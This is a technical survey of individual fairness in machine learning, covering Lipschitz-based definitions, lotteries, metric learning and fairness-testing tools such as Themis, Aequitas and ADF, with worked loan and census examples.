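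Other researchers defend lotteries as fair in themselves. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. If two patients are equally entitled to one kidney, simply giving it to one ignores the other's claim, while a lottery gives both a chance. Broome adds that if people with equal claims should have equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim can hardly deserve none, so he favours a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim. This resembles the Lipschitz condition but also requires that everyone with some claim have some chance. The rule that gives C nothing would fail that requirement if C had any claim to a loan.

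Jain and colleagues also argue that scores are estimates, and that under a fixed rule a person whose score is mistakenly low is certain to be refused. The harm grows when many organisations use the same model. They cite a count showing that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used one vendor for automated hiring. If ten employers apply the same ranking and the same cut-off, a candidate just below it is rejected by all ten. If each employer instead gives her an independent 20% chance, she has an 89% chance of at least one offer.

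The argument from claims is strongest for goods that are scarce and hard to divide, such as kidneys or interview places. It is weaker for a lender with enough money for every good applicant, which would have to tell A that it refused her by lottery even though it expected her to repay. The argument from error still applies to that lender, at least near the threshold. If the lender can't tell an applicant at 0.71 from one at 0.69, the score isn't precise enough to justify always accepting one and always refusing the other.

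### What happens to the outcome afterwards

If a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition, any later step that uses only its outcome satisfies the condition too. Computer scientists say the condition is preserved under post-processing. For example, if the tracking network in the Capital One case sorts visitors into groups in a way that satisfies the condition, the company can choose which cards to show each group however it likes, even at random. Two visitors' chances of seeing a card can differ only because their chances of being placed in each group differ, so the difference stays within the limit the condition sets.

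The guarantee no longer holds if the company also uses other information, such as the visitor's address. It also covers only the outcome the classifier draws, not the probabilities used to draw it. A lender satisfies the condition if it randomly approves A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, but if it instead approves everyone whose probability is above 0.55, it is using a hard threshold.

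Classifiers that are each fair can be unfair when combined. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows this with two advertisers who compete for one space on a page. Suppose that two women are equally qualified for a job, so the distance between them for that task is zero, and that the employer bids with probability 0.8 to show each of them its advertisement. A grocery service bids for the first woman with probability 0.5 and for the second with probability 0.1, which is fair for its own task if its metric puts them 0.4 apart. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, the first woman sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

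Each advertiser treats people fairly on its own, but equally qualified people have very different chances of seeing the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two non-trivial metrics and any rule for settling competing bids, some pair of fair classifiers will produce unfair results when combined. One remedy is to choose the advertiser at random before looking at the person. If each advertiser gets the space half the time, each woman sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4.

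### Differential privacy and the cost of many differences

Post-processing also holds for differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without revealing much about anyone in it. A randomised answer is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e*^ε. Dwork and colleagues show that this is a special case of the Lipschitz condition in which databases replace people, *D* is the relative distance, and *d* is ε times the number of records by which two databases differ. In both settings the aim is to limit how much small differences in the input affect the output, whether to protect a person's record or to stop a lender from acting on a trivial distinction between applicants.

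The connection makes it possible to use a tool called the exponential mechanism. Suppose a company assigns each customer *x* to a representative customer *y* and then treats *x* as it would treat *y*. The company's loss is the distance between *x* and *y*. The mechanism picks *y* with probability proportional to *e*^(−*d*(*x*, *y*)), so customers closer to *x* are more likely to be chosen.

How much this reduces accuracy depends on the metric's doubling dimension, the smallest *k* such that any circle (the people within some distance of a given person) can be covered by 2^*k* circles of half the radius. For points along a line, *k* is 1, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of independent ways in which people can differ. Dwork and colleagues prove that if *k* is fixed and people are not packed too closely together, the mechanism's average loss stays below a constant, however many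 people there are. That constant grows at least exponentially with *k*.

They also prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. For every *k* of 2 or more, there are metrics with a doubling dimension proportional to *k* under which any rule that satisfies the condition in relative distance has an average loss at least proportional to *k*. In many dimensions, a person can have very many moderately close neighbours who are far from one another. The condition requires giving some of her probability to the representatives of each of these neighbours, which leaves little for the representatives that suit her. They leave open whether the true loss is closer to the linear bound or the exponential one. The result concerns assignments with as many possible outcomes as people, so it does not show how much loss the condition causes in yes-or-no loan decisions.

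### Weaker versions

Researchers have loosened the condition in several ways, mostly to make it easier to satisfy or check. Here *D* is the difference between two people's outcomes, *d* is the distance between the two people, and the other letters are constants that the user picks.

| Version | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Free constant | *D* ≤ *L* × *d* | Every pair |
| Additive slack | *D* ≤ *d* + τ | Every pair |
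| Slack with exceptions | *D* ≤ *d* + τ | All but a share α of pairs |
| Local | *D* ≤ *L* × *d* | Pairs with *d* ≤ ρ |
| Neighbourhood average | Gap between a person's prediction and her neighbours' average ≤ ε | Each person |

Choosing *L* freely amounts to rescaling the metric, so the condition means little until someone fixes *L*. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) observes that every model satisfies the condition for some *L* on any finite dataset without duplicates. *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. The original condition meets this test because two people and the distance between them are enough to prove a violation, but no finite list of applicants could refute the claim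 that some *L* exists.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compute the ratio *D*/*d* for every pair in their data and call a model fair if the 99th percentile is at most 1. The percentile is more stable than the maximum, but it can completely miss unfair treatment of one person. For example, if a model approves 999 applicants and refuses one who closely resembles them, only the 999 pairs that include her have different outcomes. These are 0.2% of the 499,500 pairs, so the 99th percentile is zero, which is a perfect score.

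Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, let the difference in treatment exceed the distance between two people by up to a fixed amount, τ. With τ = 0.05, two applicants at distance zero may have approval chances five percentage points apart, so a model can violate the strict condition and still pass. They also weaken the condition by requiring it only on average over chosen sets of pairs. They warn that if one group has better credit than another on average, comparing only whole groups permits a large gap, and a lender could treat unqualified members of the first group better than qualified members of the second.

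They therefore check many overlapping sets. If a set's average distance and τ are both 0.01, at least 80% of its pairs must satisfy the ordinary condition with a slack of 0.1. This protects only people who belong to one of these sets.

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, allow some slack and a small share α of violating pairs, because a model can satisfy the perfect condition on its training set and violate it in the wider population. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task for which a perfectly fair and perfectly accurate linear model exists, but no efficient learning algorithm that requires perfect fairness can do much better than guessing. Allowing the exceptions makes efficient learning possible, and fairness carries over to new people. However, individuals and groups whose share of the population is much smaller than α may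 have no protection.

The local version applies the pairwise limit only to people within a set radius of each other. In the three-applicant example, a radius of 0.5 removes the limit between A and C but changes nothing, because the limits between A and B and between B and C already imply it. A radius of 0.2 leaves only the limit between A and B. The lender then always approves A, approves B nine times in ten and never approves C, for a loss of 0.9. It could also always approve A and B and always refuse C, for a loss of 1. A hard threshold can therefore satisfy the local version when it falls in a gap between clusters of applicants. In this case B does far better than C, although they are only half the full scale apart.

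Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, score each person by the gap between their prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a radius ρ, with closer people counting for more. They also use this score as a training penalty. When two similar people get very different predictions, the score can show which of them is out of line with the rest, which a pairwise test doesn't show. Under the local version of the condition, the score is at most *L*ρ. If every pair of neighbours satisfies *D* ≤ *L* × *d*, each neighbour's prediction is within *L*ρ of the person's own, so their average is too.

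A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the Lipschitz condition holds, because differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a woman has a 0.5 probability of approval, and her two nearest neighbours, both at distance 0.05, have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so her score is zero. Yet her probability differs from each of theirs by 0.4, eight times the Lipschitz limit of 0.05.

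Differences between a person and her neighbours can cancel out when averaged, which can hide violations across nearly a whole population. Suppose eleven people are spaced 0.05 apart on a line, with approval chances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each person's neighbours are those within 0.05. Nine of the eleven score zero because each one's chance equals the average of her neighbours' chances. The two at the ends score at most 0.05, because Zhao and Ng count each person as one of her own neighbours. But any two people's chances differ by twice the distance between them, so all 55 pairs break the Lipschitz condition.

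A person with no one else inside the radius also scores zero, since the average contains only her own prediction. Zhao and Ng acknowledge both problems. They report the number of isolated people separately and check the averages by measuring the differences between neighbours directly. Those differences also fell when they trained models with a stronger penalty on the score, so cancellation did not account for the whole improvement in their experiments.

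## Who decides which people are similar?

The Lipschitz condition needs a similarity metric, and Dwork and colleagues did not want the company making the decisions to choose it alone. They imagined that a regulator would impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose one, and that it would stay public and open to revision. Ideally, the metric would reflect who is truly similar for the task or, where nobody knows, the best approximation that society can agree on. They said that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was one of the most challenging parts of their proposal.

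Dwork and colleagues also pointed out that many institutions already use metrics. A credit score places loan applicants on a single scale, and some colleges combine grades and test scores. They thought existing machine-learning methods could partly automate measuring distances between people in the same group, but that comparing people from different groups might take human judgement. Nine years later, in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks. They thought this was why practitioners had dismissed individual fairness as impractical.

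### Distance over raw features

Without an agreed metric, researchers often compute one from the features they already have. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. It works for any two people without a human judge. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) note that expert judgements of similarity can be costly. Their experiments follow common practice and use cosine similarity, another formula based on the features, instead of an expert.

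These formulas depend on how the features are scaled. Take three loan applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40,000 | 10 years |
| Ben | 43,000 | 6 years |
| Clara | 44,000 | 10 years |

If the lender records income in thousands, Anna is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away from Ben and 4 away from Clara, so Clara is more similar to her. If the lender records income in single units, Anna is about 3,000 away from Ben and 4,000 away from Clara, so Ben is more similar to her.

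This can change whether a model passes. Suppose the lender rescales both versions so that an income gap of 10,000 by itself counts as a distance of 1. Anna and Ben are then 0.5 apart in the first version and 0.3 apart in the second. A model that gives Anna a 90% chance of approval and Ben a 50% chance satisfies the Lipschitz condition in the first version and violates it in the second.

A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data. This removes the effect of units but makes the result depend on who else applied. If the standard deviations are 20,000 for income and 5 years for credit history, Clara is closer to Anna (a distance of 0.20) than to Ben (0.81). Among applicants with very similar incomes, the standard deviations might be 2,000 and 10 years, which would make Clara closer to Ben (1.55) than to Anna (2.00). Any such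 formula implies how much income is equivalent to a year of credit history, and the data alone can't determine the right amount for lending. Euclidean distance also treats differences in every column as relevant, including those in a proxy such as a postcode.

### Asking an arbiter for distances

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, leaves these judgements to a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. The arbiter does not have to explain her metric. She only answers two kinds of question:

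- Is applicant *a* more similar to *b* or to *c*?
- How far apart are *a* and *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1?

Ilvento expects the first kind of question to be fairly easy to answer and the second to be hard, since few people are used to giving consistent numerical distances. Her method therefore uses as few of the hard questions as possible.

Because the Lipschitz condition sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, a lender that uses distances that are too small still satisfies it, so the method only has to avoid overestimating. It picks one applicant *r* as a reference point and estimates the distance between any two others as

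|*D*(*r*, *x*) − *D*(*r*, *y*)|,

where *D* is the arbiter's own metric. If *x* is 0.5 from *r* and *y* is 0.3 from *r*, then *x* and *y* must be at least 0.2 apart, so 0.2 is a safe estimate.

To find the distances from *r*, the arbiter answers enough easy questions to sort everybody from nearest to farthest. She then gives numerical distances for the first and last people on the list. If these differ by more than a chosen error α, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise, it assigns the first person's distance to everyone in that part of the list.

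Sorting 1,000 applicants takes around 10,000 easy questions. The number of hard questions grows only with 1/α or the logarithm of the number of applicants, whichever is larger. Asking about every pair would take 499,500 hard questions. Ilvento proves that the estimates never exceed the arbiter's own distances by more than α.

The drawback is that some estimates are far too small. If two applicants are both 0.4 from *r*, their estimated distance is zero, so the lender would have to treat them identically even though the arbiter might put them 0.8 apart. Using several reference points and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

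The arbiter has not seen new applicants. Ilvento therefore assumes that an algorithm can learn from someone's features whether they lie within a given distance of a reference point. The limit on overestimates can then fail for a small share of pairs. If no algorithm can learn this, she suggests, the judgement may be too complex to automate, and people may always have to oversee such decisions.

### Learning the metric from examples

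Mukherjee and colleagues learn the weights from examples of people or things that deserve the same treatment. Their metric has the form

*d*(*x*, *y*) = (φ(*x*) − φ(*y*))ᵀ Σ (φ(*x*) − φ(*y*)),

where φ turns each person into a list of numbers and Σ is a table of weights. In the simplest case, this multiplies each squared difference by its own weight and adds up the results. Other entries in Σ let two features count jointly. Statisticians call this family Mahalanobis distances, though many define the distance as the square root of this expression.

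The first of their two methods, FACE, starts from groups whose members someone considers comparable. Differences within such a group should not matter, so FACE makes the metric ignore the directions in which members vary most. The random part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. But if members also differ in ways relevant to the task, some error can remain no matter how many examples are used.

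The second method, EXPLORE, starts from pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a judge calls two people comparable with probability 2/(1 + *e*^*d*), where *d* is the distance between them. The probability is 100% at distance 0, 54% at distance 1 and 9% at distance 3. EXPLORE then chooses the weights that make the labels most likely. Because it allows for some randomness in the answers, it works better than FACE when judges are inconsistent, while FACE usually does better when the groups are clean.

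Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Ordinary embeddings place European-American names closer to pleasant words than African-American names are. The researchers assumed that all personal names are comparable, since a program that screens CVs should treat them alike. They used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as examples. With the learned metrics, five of seven racist, sexist or ageist associations were no longer statistically significant. Useful associations remained, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words. Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male terms.

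In the test on the Adult census data, no human judged who was similar. Two people counted as comparable if they had opposite genders and were on the same side of the $50,000 income line, and as not comparable if they were on different sides. Income was also what the classifier had to predict, so if an employer had underpaid a woman, the metric would learn to treat her as different from a better-paid man with the same skills.

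*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) discusses an earlier proposal that puts all creditworthy borrowers at distance zero from one another. This provides a source for the metric, but it ties fairness to whatever the lender is trying to predict. A college that wanted its metric to compensate for past discrimination would need a different source.

### Judging pairs without a metric

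Gillen and colleagues propose a method in which nobody has to specify the distance between two people. In each round, the algorithm receives *k* applicants and sets the probability of choosing each. A regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" then names the pairs whose probabilities are too far apart, without saying by how much. The algorithm uses these reports to narrow down the hidden metric, which Gillen and colleagues assume is a Mahalanobis distance.

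They prove that the algorithm exceeds the regulator's limits by more than ε in at most a fixed number of rounds, however long it runs. With *m* features, that number is proportional to *k*²*m*² log(*m*/ε), so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples it. Over *T* rounds, the algorithm's total shortfall against the best fair policy grows roughly with √*T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

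Under this scheme, the regulator must check every pair of applicants in every round, which means 45 pairs for ten applicants, and the proof assumes that he never misses a violation. The guarantee also applies only to people in the same round, so it doesn't cover an applicant whom the algorithm treats worse in the first round than a similar applicant in the tenth.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) describes an experiment that collected the judgements before training. It used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records that takes its name from a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants and decided whether each pair should get the same prediction. The students received no guidance about fairness and did not see who had reoffended. For each student, an algorithm then looked for the most accurate model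 that respected the pairs the student had marked as equal.

The students did not have to agree, because each had a separately trained model, but a court that uses one model for every defendant has to combine the judgements somehow.

### When judges disagree

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that, in many fields, people agree about fairness more than they disagree. Ilvento assumes for her main results that there is either one consistent arbiter or several who always agree, but she doubts a real panel would agree on everything and would be concerned if it did. For small disagreements, she suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. This protects an applicant if even one arbiter considers her similar to someone who got better treatment. But adding arbiters can only tighten the rule, and a large, varied panel could leave the lender little choice but to treat everybody alike.

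Ilvento recommends that arbiters who strongly disagree discuss the specific case, because one of them may know more about some group of applicants, or the data they were shown may be wrong. If society has no settled view of who is similar, she thinks a fair procedure may be a better aim than fair outcomes. She leaves open who should select the arbiters, and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. Her method can keep a separate metric for each arbiter, so a regulator could replace one arbiter without starting again.

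Arbiters' answers may also depend on what information they see. A year's gap in a college applicant's record could mean that she was ill or that her school suspended her, and an arbiter who sees only the gap can't tell which. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this with 14 pairs of real defendants. One group of participants saw only four facts about each defendant's criminal history. Three other groups saw the same pairs with different selections of features, including one with race. The experimenters assigned participants to the four groups at random, so a consistent difference between the groups' answers would show that the extra information had changed who seemed similar.

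*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) instead left race out of the defendants' descriptions. Ten annotators considered 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, and decided whether a risk assessment system should treat the two people in each pair similarly. In a second study, 30 Black and 30 white respondents gave 12,000 judgements on whether the gap between two defendants' scores was acceptable.

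Each respondent in the second study judged only defendants of their own race, so any difference between the two groups' answers could be due to the respondents or the defendants. No pair included both a Black and a white defendant, so the answers do not directly show how similar a Black defendant is to a white one. Dwork and colleagues expected to need human judgement for this kind of comparison.

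### What a sample of distances can guarantee

Even a panel in perfect agreement could judge only a small share of all pairs. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, 100,000 random pairs are just 0.2% of the total. Gillen and colleagues can still limit violations for every pair because a Mahalanobis distance has a limited number of weights, so they can use judgements about some pairs to infer the distances between others. Kim and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the metric, so they can't infer the remaining distances with certainty from the sampled ones. To be sure of treating all the remaining pairs fairly, a lender would have to assume that each distance might be zero, and give practically everyone the same chance of a loan.

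Averages are much easier to learn. A random sample of pairs gives a good estimate of the average distance in a large set of pairs, much as a poll estimates the average opinion in a country. A sample is therefore enough for Kim and colleagues' averaged version of the Lipschitz condition, which allows a slack of τ in each of many overlapping sets. The number of sampled pairs this takes is roughly proportional to

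log(*N*/δ) / (γτ²),

where *N* is the number of sets, δ is the allowed risk of failure and γ is the share of sampled pairs that fall in the smallest set. The complexity of the metric does not appear in the formula.

The required sample grows slowly with the number of sets. With a 5% risk of failure, going from a thousand sets to a million increases it by about 70%. Halving τ quadruples it, and halving the size of the smallest set doubles it. Protecting small minorities therefore takes many samples, although a regulator can deliberately sample more pairs that include them. Kim and colleagues also prove that some growth with log *N* is unavoidable. In the worst case, an algorithm with fewer samples either breaks the guarantee or makes predictions hardly better than if it had no distances at all. This rules out protecting every large set of pairs, because there are far too many such sets.

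Another approach is to predict the missing similarities. FairExpand, a method from Salganik and colleagues, does this for networks, such as scientific papers linked by citations, where the similarity of only some pairs is known. It first trains the model to give those pairs similar outputs. It then uses the outputs to predict which other pairs are similar, adds some random pairs to reach new parts of the network, and trains again.

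Bias here is each pair's similarity multiplied by the squared difference between its outputs, summed over all pairs. On Pubmed, a citation network, bias fell from 2,094 with ordinary training to 1,526 with the known pairs alone and 1,425 with FairExpand, while the F1 score barely changed. On another network, Coauthor, bias fell from 32,624 with ordinary training to 8,021 with the known pairs alone and 2,780 with FairExpand, but the F1 score also dropped, from 0.92 to 0.88 and 0.78. On Cora, the known pairs alone did slightly better than FairExpand.

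The known similarities in these experiments came from the cosine formula, not from experts. The results show that a program can extend a similarity computed from the features. Extending human judgements that depend on more than the features is probably harder. A low bias score can also mean the model gives everyone nearly the same output. On Cora, one competing method had a bias of zero and an F1 score of only 0.37.

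### The effect of the tolerance

Many tests of individual fairness ignore differences in treatment below some tolerance, and the choice of tolerance can decide which of two models looks fairer. Suppose the first model's treatment differs by 0.12 within every pair of similar people, while the second's differs by 0.5 in one pair out of ten and not at all in the rest. With a tolerance of 0.05, the average excess over the tolerance is 0.07 for the first model and 0.045 for the second, so the second looks fairer. With a tolerance of 0.15, the averages are zero and 0.035, so the first looks fairer.

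*Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem with tests that base their tolerance on how far apart the model being tested places people internally. If a model spreads people further apart, its tolerance rises and its bias score falls, even if its predictions stay the same. Among four training methods applied to MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the tolerances ranged from 0.275 to 0.416.

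They then compared seven methods on eICU, another hospital database, first with each method's own tolerance and then with a shared tolerance of 0.06. Under the shared tolerance, CATS moved from seventh place to first and FairGrad from first to second. Their scores were close, at 0.300 and 0.307, and each was an average of only three runs. These tests compared predictions for different tasks, such as a patient's risk of death and length of stay, so the rankings do not measure discrimination by race or gender.

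The researchers tried five shared tolerances on MIMIC-III, from 0.15 to 0.45, and the ranking of the seven methods hardly changed. GradNorm had the lowest bias every time, and only ERM and FairGrad ever changed places. The scores did change a great deal, with GradNorm's falling from 0.283 at the lowest tolerance to 0.093 at the highest.

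## How often do standard classifiers change their answer when only a sensitive attribute changes?

Since 2017, researchers have tested many trained classifiers by changing only a sensitive attribute and checking whether the answer changes. Their published figures range from under 0.01% to 98%, partly because they measured different things. Some estimated the share of all possible inputs for which the answer changes. Others counted the failures a search program could find, or checked only whether any failure exists. Most used small models and a few public datasets, so we can't infer from their figures how often the systems lenders use today would fail.

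### Random inputs

Galhotra and colleagues took the first broad set of measurements in 2017, when they ran Themis on 20 classifiers. Eight came from four ordinary learning methods, and the other twelve came from four methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender. They used the German Credit data and the Adult census dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To balance the two outcomes, they trained on 600 people from German Credit and about 15,500 from Adult.

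Themis generates random inputs by choosing each feature's value uniformly from those permitted. An input counts as a failure if switching the sensitive attribute to at least one other value changes the classifier's answer.

The ordinary classifiers rarely changed their answer when only gender or race changed. On the census data, their swap rates for gender were below 0.01% in three cases and 0.32% in the fourth, and their rates for race ranged from 0.01% to 2.80%. On the credit data, the rates for gender ranged from under 0.01% to 2.41%. Logistic regression, which computes a score from a weighted sum of the features, had the highest rate on each dataset.

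Some of the classifiers designed to avoid discrimination did much worse. One was a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of questions about their features. It was trained to prevent discrimination by gender, but changing the gender flipped its answer for 11.27% of inputs, and changing the race flipped it for 38.40%. The method aimed at equal rates for men and women and nearly achieved them, with a gap of 0.52 percentage points, because two opposite effects almost cancelled. About 5.9% of inputs must have received a better answer as one gender, and about 5.4% as the other.

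Another method reduced the effect of race but left a large effect of gender. After training to avoid racial discrimination, a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each feature as separate evidence, had a swap rate of 0.08% for race and 34.50% for gender. Overall, Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the special methods beat the ordinary ones.

Small differences between these figures may be due to sampling error. Galhotra and colleagues proved that, over all possible inputs, the gap in approval rates between groups can't exceed the swap rate. Yet for logistic regression on the credit data, they measured a gap of 3.94% and a swap rate of 2.41%. Sampling error probably explains this, because Themis estimates both numbers from a limited number of random inputs.

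They also tested several attributes together. The decision tree's swap rate was 11.2% for gender alone and 36.6% for race alone (slightly different from the first measurement). It rose to 52.5% for the two together and 77.2% with marital status added. The highest rate was 98.1%, for country of birth and race together in an ordinary classifier whose rate for race alone was 0.05%. The study's abstract attributes the 98% to techniques for removing discrimination, but the detailed results list it under the ordinary classifier.

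The 98.1% figure shows that nearly every input has at least one combination of country and race that would reverse its result, but a typical change of country and race may leave the result the same. Gender has only one alternative value in the census data, while about 40 countries and five races make roughly 200 combinations. An input fails if any of the 199 alternatives changes the answer. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, about 98% of inputs would fail.

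### Searching near known failures

Random sampling is a slow way to collect examples of discrimination. If the swap rate is 0.3%, a tester needs over 300 random inputs on average to find each failure, and a developer who wants to repair a model may need thousands of failures. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presented a faster tool, Aequitas, which searches in two stages.

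The first stage tests random inputs, as Themis does, and keeps the ones that fail. If 1% of all inputs fail, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one failure.

The second stage starts from each failure and explores the inputs around it. It changes one non-sensitive feature by one unit, such as weekly hours from 40 to 41, repeats the swap test, and then continues from the new input. This works because most models give similar scores to similar inputs. For example, a woman might score 0.68 against a threshold of 0.70, but 0.71 if she were listed as a man. If an extra hour of work adds 0.001 to both scores, the new input fails too.

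In the simplest version of the second stage, the program picks the feature and the direction of the change at random. A better version learns which direction tends to produce failures, and the best one also learns which features to change.

Udeshi and colleagues trained six classifiers on about 32,000 census records and searched for inputs where changing only gender changed the answer. They also estimated how often this happened for each classifier, using repeated samples of uniformly random inputs. Then they retrained each classifier with some of the failures the search had found.

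| Classifier | Swap rate | Failures among inputs from the search | Swap rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.33% | 1.22% | 0.12% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 2.90% | 0.28% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 6.65% | 0.027% |
| Fairness-trained support vector machine | 3.86% | 70.32% | 2.89% |
| Decision tree and random forest combined | 7.73% | 37.90% | 6.06% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 34.98% | 6.68% |

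A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, and a random forest combines the answers of many decision trees. The version other researchers had designed to be fair failed about twelve times as often as the ordinary support vector machine, much like the special methods in the Themis study.

The 70% figure highlighted in the abstract of the Aequitas study is a search yield, the share of failures among the inputs that the search generated. It is easy to mistake for a swap rate, but the search concentrates on areas where it has already found failures, so a high yield mostly reflects a good search. The random forest had more than twice the swap rate of the fairness-trained support vector machine but only half the yield.

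#### Retraining with the failures

Aequitas first adds a batch of failures equal to 1–2% of the training data and retrains the classifier. If the estimated swap rate falls, it keeps the new classifier and adds a batch about twice as large. It stops when the rate no longer falls. On average, this removed 43% of the failures, ranging from 22% for the combined classifier to 94% for the decision tree.

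Udeshi and colleagues describe the improvement as guaranteed because the program discards any retrained classifier with a higher estimated rate. But if the first attempt fails, the developer gets the original classifier back.

The generated people also need labels before they can be used as training data. Because they aren't real, they have no actual incomes to compare with the $50,000 threshold. Udeshi and colleagues suggest labeling them by majority vote among several classifiers, but leave the problem outside the scope of their work. If those classifiers share a bias, the new labels will probably reflect it.

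They give no accuracy figures for the retrained classifiers, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost in exchange for the improvement. They also measured only gender. Race is worth checking too, because in the Themis results a classifier that was barely sensitive to one of these attributes was highly sensitive to the other.

### Using gradients to find failures faster

Aequitas finds by trial and error which changes are useful, and uses the same findings for every input. A neural network allows a more precise search because a program can calculate its gradient, which describes how its score would respond to a small change in each feature. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the gradient in a tool called ADF.

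ADF starts from a real record and makes a copy with a different sensitive value, choosing the value that changes the network's output most. If both versions get the same decision, ADF calculates the gradient for each. It then makes the same changes to both versions, choosing features that push both scores towards the threshold. Because the scores differ, one may cross the threshold before the other, which produces a discriminatory pair. ADF makes up to ten attempts from each record.

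Once ADF has found a pair, it searches nearby for more. In this stage, it is more likely to change the features that influence the scores least, so that the two versions will probably stay on opposite sides of the threshold.

In the worked example, a census record passes the swap test for gender. ADF changes several features, including weekly hours from 40 to 41, and the new input fails. It still fails when the hours are put back to 40 and the other changes are kept. But the first step also changed the person's country from "missing" to a country on the list, because ADF treats country codes as ordinary numbers. An input that is one step away in the data may therefore describe a very different person.

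Zhang and colleagues tested ADF on six-layer neural networks. They used the census and credit data, plus records from a Portuguese bank, where the task is to predict which clients will open a term deposit. They also estimated swap rates from random inputs before and after retraining. These rates can be compared directly with the search yields. The yields below are calculated from their counts.

| Data and attribute | Yield of Aequitas | Yield of ADF | Swap rate | Swap rate after retraining with ADF |
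|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 11% | 52% | 10.88% | 2.26% |
| Census, race | 9% | 40% | 9.75% | 6.15% |
| Census, gender | 9% | 18% | 3.14% | 1.65% |
| Bank, age | 27% | 52% | 4.60% | 1.19% |
| Credit, age | 39% | 59% | 27.93% | 12.05% |
| Credit, gender | 15% | 23% | 7.68% | 3.93% |

For age in the census data, one network gave a yield of 11% with Aequitas and 52% with ADF, although its swap rate was the same. The yields also can't be used to rank the networks, because ADF had the same yield for age in the census and bank data even though the census network's swap rate was more than twice the bank network's.

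The swap rates also depend heavily on the model. Udeshi and colleagues found a rate of 0.39% for gender with a neural network on the census data, while Zhang and colleagues found 3.14% with a different network on the same data. Both studies used random inputs, so neither rate describes a sample of real people, and neither describes neural networks in general.

When Zhang and colleagues retrained the networks with inputs from ADF, failures fell by 57% on average, compared with 45% for inputs from Aequitas. Each time, they added a random 5% of the failures to the training data, and they averaged the results over five repeats. In the census data, the failure rate fell by almost four fifths for age but by little more than a third for race. After retraining, the credit network still changed its answer for 12% of inputs when only age changed.

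#### Searching without access to the network

To calculate a gradient exactly, a tester needs the network's internal weights, which a company may refuse to share. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, estimate it from the outside. If *f*(*x*) is the network's score for an input *x*, the response to feature *i* is approximately

(*f*(*x* with feature *i* raised by *h*) − *f*(*x*)) / *h*.

For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x*² has an exact gradient of 4 at *x* = 2. With *h* = 0.001, the formula gives (2.001² − 2²) / 0.001 = 4.001.

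For a network with 20 features, each estimate requires 21 scores: one for the original input and one for each altered version. MAFT saves time by sending the altered versions through the network in a single batch. If *h* is too small, rounding errors outweigh the difference between the scores, so Wang and colleagues recommend a step of one unit for data like the census records.

MAFT was compared with earlier tools on 14 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. It found 8% more failures than ADF and worked 71% faster. It found almost 15 times as many failures as Aequitas but produced them 28% more slowly.

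These are all measures of search performance. Wang and colleagues give no swap rates, so their results don't show how often the networks discriminate. MAFT adds a way for an outside auditor to find examples, provided the company lets the auditor see scores. If the company returns only "approve" or "refuse", most small changes leave the answer unchanged and the formula gives zero.

### Proving that no failure exists

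Testing random inputs can miss rare failures, so showing that a classifier has none takes a proof. If 1,000 random inputs all pass, the true swap rate could still be about 0.3%, since a classifier with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. For a model with billions of possible inputs, a 0.3% rate means millions of failures.

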